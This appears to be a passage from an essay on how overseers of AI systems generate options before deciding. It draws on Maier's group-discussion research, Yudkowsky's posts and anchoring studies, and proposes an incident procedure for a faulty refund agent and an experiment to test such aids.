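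Discussion can also end the search for options too soon. *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, by the psychologist Norman Maier (1967), describes research that scored each proposed solution as the number of favourable comments minus the number of unfavourable ones. When a solution reached a score of 15, leaderless groups of three or four people adopted it about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality. Better solutions that came up later had little chance of being adopted.

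Overseers can ask for a second solution after the group has agreed on one. In experiments with untrained leaders, the second solution tended to be better than the first. Maier thought this was because the dominant person had already won the argument and stopped steering the discussion. Asking for a second solution could nearly double the length of a meeting, so it suits a release committee better than an incident team.

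Maier also gives good reasons for group discussion. People who take part in a decision understand it better, know why the group rejected the alternatives, and are more willing to make it work. An incident team can get the benefits of both working alone and talking if its members write their lists separately and then discuss them.

A company can also pool ideas before it needs them. Gettys's team stored many people's guesses about majors in a computer. After users had listed their own guesses for a new case, the computer showed them the stored ones that fitted it. This raised the chance of having the right answer by nine or ten percentage points, for both students and professional advisers. People could recognise a plausible answer they had failed to recall. The computer's list contained almost everything the users thought of themselves, so the computer alone would have done about as well.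 That might not be true for a new kind of AI failure, which would be missing from the stored ideas.

### Holding off, and five minutes by the clock

*Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends waiting before settling on an answer. It cites a study in which 24 people predicted a choice they were going to make. They gave the likelier option an average probability of 66%, but 23 of them went on to choose it. In Yudkowsky's view, someone who can guess their answer has probably already decided, even if they heard the question only half a second ago.

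*Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* takes its rule from Maier, as described by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. The rule is that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as it can before anyone suggests a solution. The post quotes Dawes's account of an experiment in which people played three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers rotate among three jobs, although the least able worker struggles with the harder ones. An efficiency expert says that output would rise by 20% if each worker kept to one job. Groups without Maier's rule immediately argued about productivity and boredom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a third option, in which the two abler workers swap jobs and the least able worker stays on the easiest one, which raises output by 19%.

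A reader commented that he could not find the passage in his copy of Dawes's book, but he may not have had the first edition, which the post cites. Maier's own article supports the advice. He reports that solutions are better and more readily accepted when a leader delays the rush to propose them. But neither Dawes's account nor Maier's article gives the size of the improvement, and Maier was largely reviewing his own research.

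Another reader objected that the rule seems to invite "analysis paralysis". A third replied that the rule is about how to divide the available time, not how much time to take. That is a fair answer for a release committee, whose meeting has a fixed length, but an incident team should still stop the damage before discussing its cause. It is also hard to stop ideas from coming to mind. One commenter had learned on a training course to write early solutions down, use them to examine the problem, and keep going.

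*The Third Alternative* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is about people who defend a policy by comparing it only with doing nothing. Yudkowsky says such false dilemmas sometimes arise honestly, because better alternatives are hard to see. At other times, people don't want to find a better alternative because it would undermine the policy they already prefer. They keep searching when the best option so far is inconvenient and stop as soon as they find a convenient one.

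*The Third Alternative* recommends deciding to look for a better option, then spending five minutes, timed with a clock, trying to think of one. Otherwise, according to the essay, people close their eyes for a moment and report that there were no alternatives. It also suggests asking yourself whether you would be glad to find a better policy or feel "a tiny flash of reluctance" at giving up the current one. An executive with a launch date could usefully ask this before a release meeting.

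The post includes no experiment to support the five minutes. Gettys's results indirectly support setting a minimum search time, since people with unlimited time stopped too soon and believed they had missed little. But the students who returned after a week mostly elaborated on earlier ideas, so five more minutes of thinking about the problem in the same way may produce little. Using the time to try general prompts or a new objective would probably work better. The economist Robin Hanson tried the exercise on the post's example, looking for a better way to achieve what belief in Santa Claus does for children, and reported that he had failed. Even a failed search is worth five minutes, because it shows that a better option is at least not easy to find.

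### Answering before the AI does

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view or decision before they see an agent's recommendation. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people decide whether and when to see the AI's output.

If reviewers listed their options before seeing the AI's answer, the list would also show much of what they thought of without help, which an approval log doesn't. It would leave out any options they didn't write down.

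The main risk of answering first is that people become attached to what they have written, as the doctors who used AMIE tended to. No group in that trial saw AMIE's list first, so the trial can't show whether answering first helped or harmed the doctors. In Gettys's research, students read about a young man who had inherited a car dealership, and wrote a story explaining why it succeeded or failed. When they wrote at least five other stories, they kept returning to the causes in the first, such as his personality or the economy. Writing the alternatives didn't remove the first story's effect on their later predictions.

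An overseer could reduce this risk by writing several options instead of one answer, and adding the reasons later. If this took thirty seconds per request, a reviewer with forty requests a day would spend 20 minutes on it. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. It makes more sense to require this method only for actions that are hard to undo.

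### A procedure for a ten-minute incident call

The procedure below is a proposal that combines this evidence. It is untested as a whole, and the times are guesses. The example is the customer-service agent that is paying refunds into the wrong accounts.

| Minutes | What the team does | In the refund incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Take a holding action that is easy to undo | Stop all refunds, including those that staff pay by hand |
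| 1–3 | Four people separately list explanations and actions, without talking | The engineer writes "undo the update", the fraud analyst "criminals are changing account details", the payments manager "ask the banks to return the money" and the support lead "phone customers to check their details" |
| 3–5 | One person merges the lists while nobody argues for or against anything | The team has two explanations and three actions, since undoing the update implies that the update is at fault |
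| 5–7 | Ask an AI which *kinds* of explanation or action are missing, then fill them in | The AI mentions the data that the agent reads, and the engineer adds "the customer records are wrong" |
| 7–10 | Each person privately marks a preference, then the team discusses and the leader chooses | Compare ten wrong payments with an old backup of the records before undoing the update, and meet again in half an hour |

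The holding action comes first so that less harm occurs in the minutes that follow, and it covers staff as well as the agent in case the customer records are wrong. Butler and colleagues' results suggest that people could split the two minutes of writing, spending one on how to stop the harm and the other on how to get refunds to customers safely.

The team asks the AI for kinds of response rather than a remedy because general cues helped students more than examples did. The team asks after making its own list, so the AI is less likely to limit what people think of. The AI should not be the model under suspicion. If no other model is available, the team could use a prepared card of general prompts instead. Keeping preferences private is meant to stop early support for one option from building up before people have considered the rest.

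A rough calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose that, after the holding action, the alternative is for one person to act at once on their own list. If the team gains as much from pooling as Gettys's students did, its chance of having the true explanation rises by 0.205. Let V be the value of having the true explanation and h the damage that continues each minute despite the holding action. The other nine minutes are worthwhile if:

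0.205V > 9h

This holds when V is more than about 44h, so the team should use the procedure if having the true explanation would prevent more damage than the fault will cause in about 44 minutes. If the holding action has stopped nearly all of the damage, the delay adds little harm. If the damage is still severe, or the fault is familiar and has a reliable fix, the team should act at once. The calculation leaves out the AI's contribution and the risk that a longer list leads to a worse choice.

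### An experiment with real overseers

To find out which of these methods help overseers, researchers would have to test them on overseers. They could recruit people who already respond to software incidents and give each of them eight simulated AI incidents, four familiar and four new. They would randomly give each person either three or 15 minutes per incident, and one of four kinds of aid:

| Aid | What the person receives |
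|---|---|
| None | The incident report and the usual controls |
| General prompts | The same, plus questions such as "What could you limit?" |
| AI list | The same as the group without aid, plus ten AI-written responses from the start |
| Own list, then AI list | The same ten responses, but only after writing a list of their own |

The researchers would remove the best response from the AI's list in a random half of the incidents. They could then see whether people find that response themselves, and whether people are more likely to find it if they write their own list first.

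Specialists would separately list responses to each incident, and the researchers would merge these into the expert list. They would add any new responses from the participants, so that participants get credit for good ideas the specialists missed. Raters who don't know which aid anyone received would then score every response from 0 to 100. Scores from half of the raters would determine which response is best, and scores from the other half would determine its value. This prevents a response that ranked first partly by luck from exaggerating the losses.

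Each person would receive four scores for each incident: coverage (the share of the good responses on the expert list that they considered), generation loss, selection loss, and delay. The average quality of a person's options would be a poor substitute, because Del Missier and colleagues found that it falls as people list more options, even though the best option tends to improve.

Suppose the best response is worth 90. One responder considers two responses, worth 55 and 40, and chooses the better one after two minutes. Another considers the best response but picks the one worth 55 after nine minutes:

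| | Generation loss | Selection loss | Delay | Result if each minute costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, quick choice | 35 | 0 | 2 minutes | 51 |
| Full list, slow choice | 0 | 35 | 9 minutes | 37 |

The aid that eliminated the generation loss led to a worse result here, which a study that measured only coverage would miss.

The hardest part is finding out which options people considered. In *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* (Schweizer, Schmalenberger and colleagues, 2016), 48 students pressed a button whenever an option came to mind. They had eight seconds to think of options and eight more to say them aloud, then chose one. They pressed the button more often than they named an option, perhaps because they ran out of time to speak. Responders could instead type a few words for each idea. But being asked to record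 ideas may lead people to look for more, so half of those without an aid should list their options only after choosing. If they choose worse than the half who record ideas as they go, recording itself helps.

The researchers could also study pooled groups without recruiting more people. They could merge the lists of four randomly chosen people who worked without an aid, then calculate the coverage and generation loss of the combined list. They would need real teams to measure selection loss, because somebody has to choose from the merged list.

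The number of participants depends on the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's average losses over the eight incidents. If σ is 16 and the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 points, they need about 40 people for each aid, or 160 altogether. To detect a 10-point difference in an aid's benefit between the short and long time limits, they need about 80 people for each of the eight combinations of aid and time limit, or 640 altogether. Few companies have that many incident responders, so several would have to run the same simulations and share the results.
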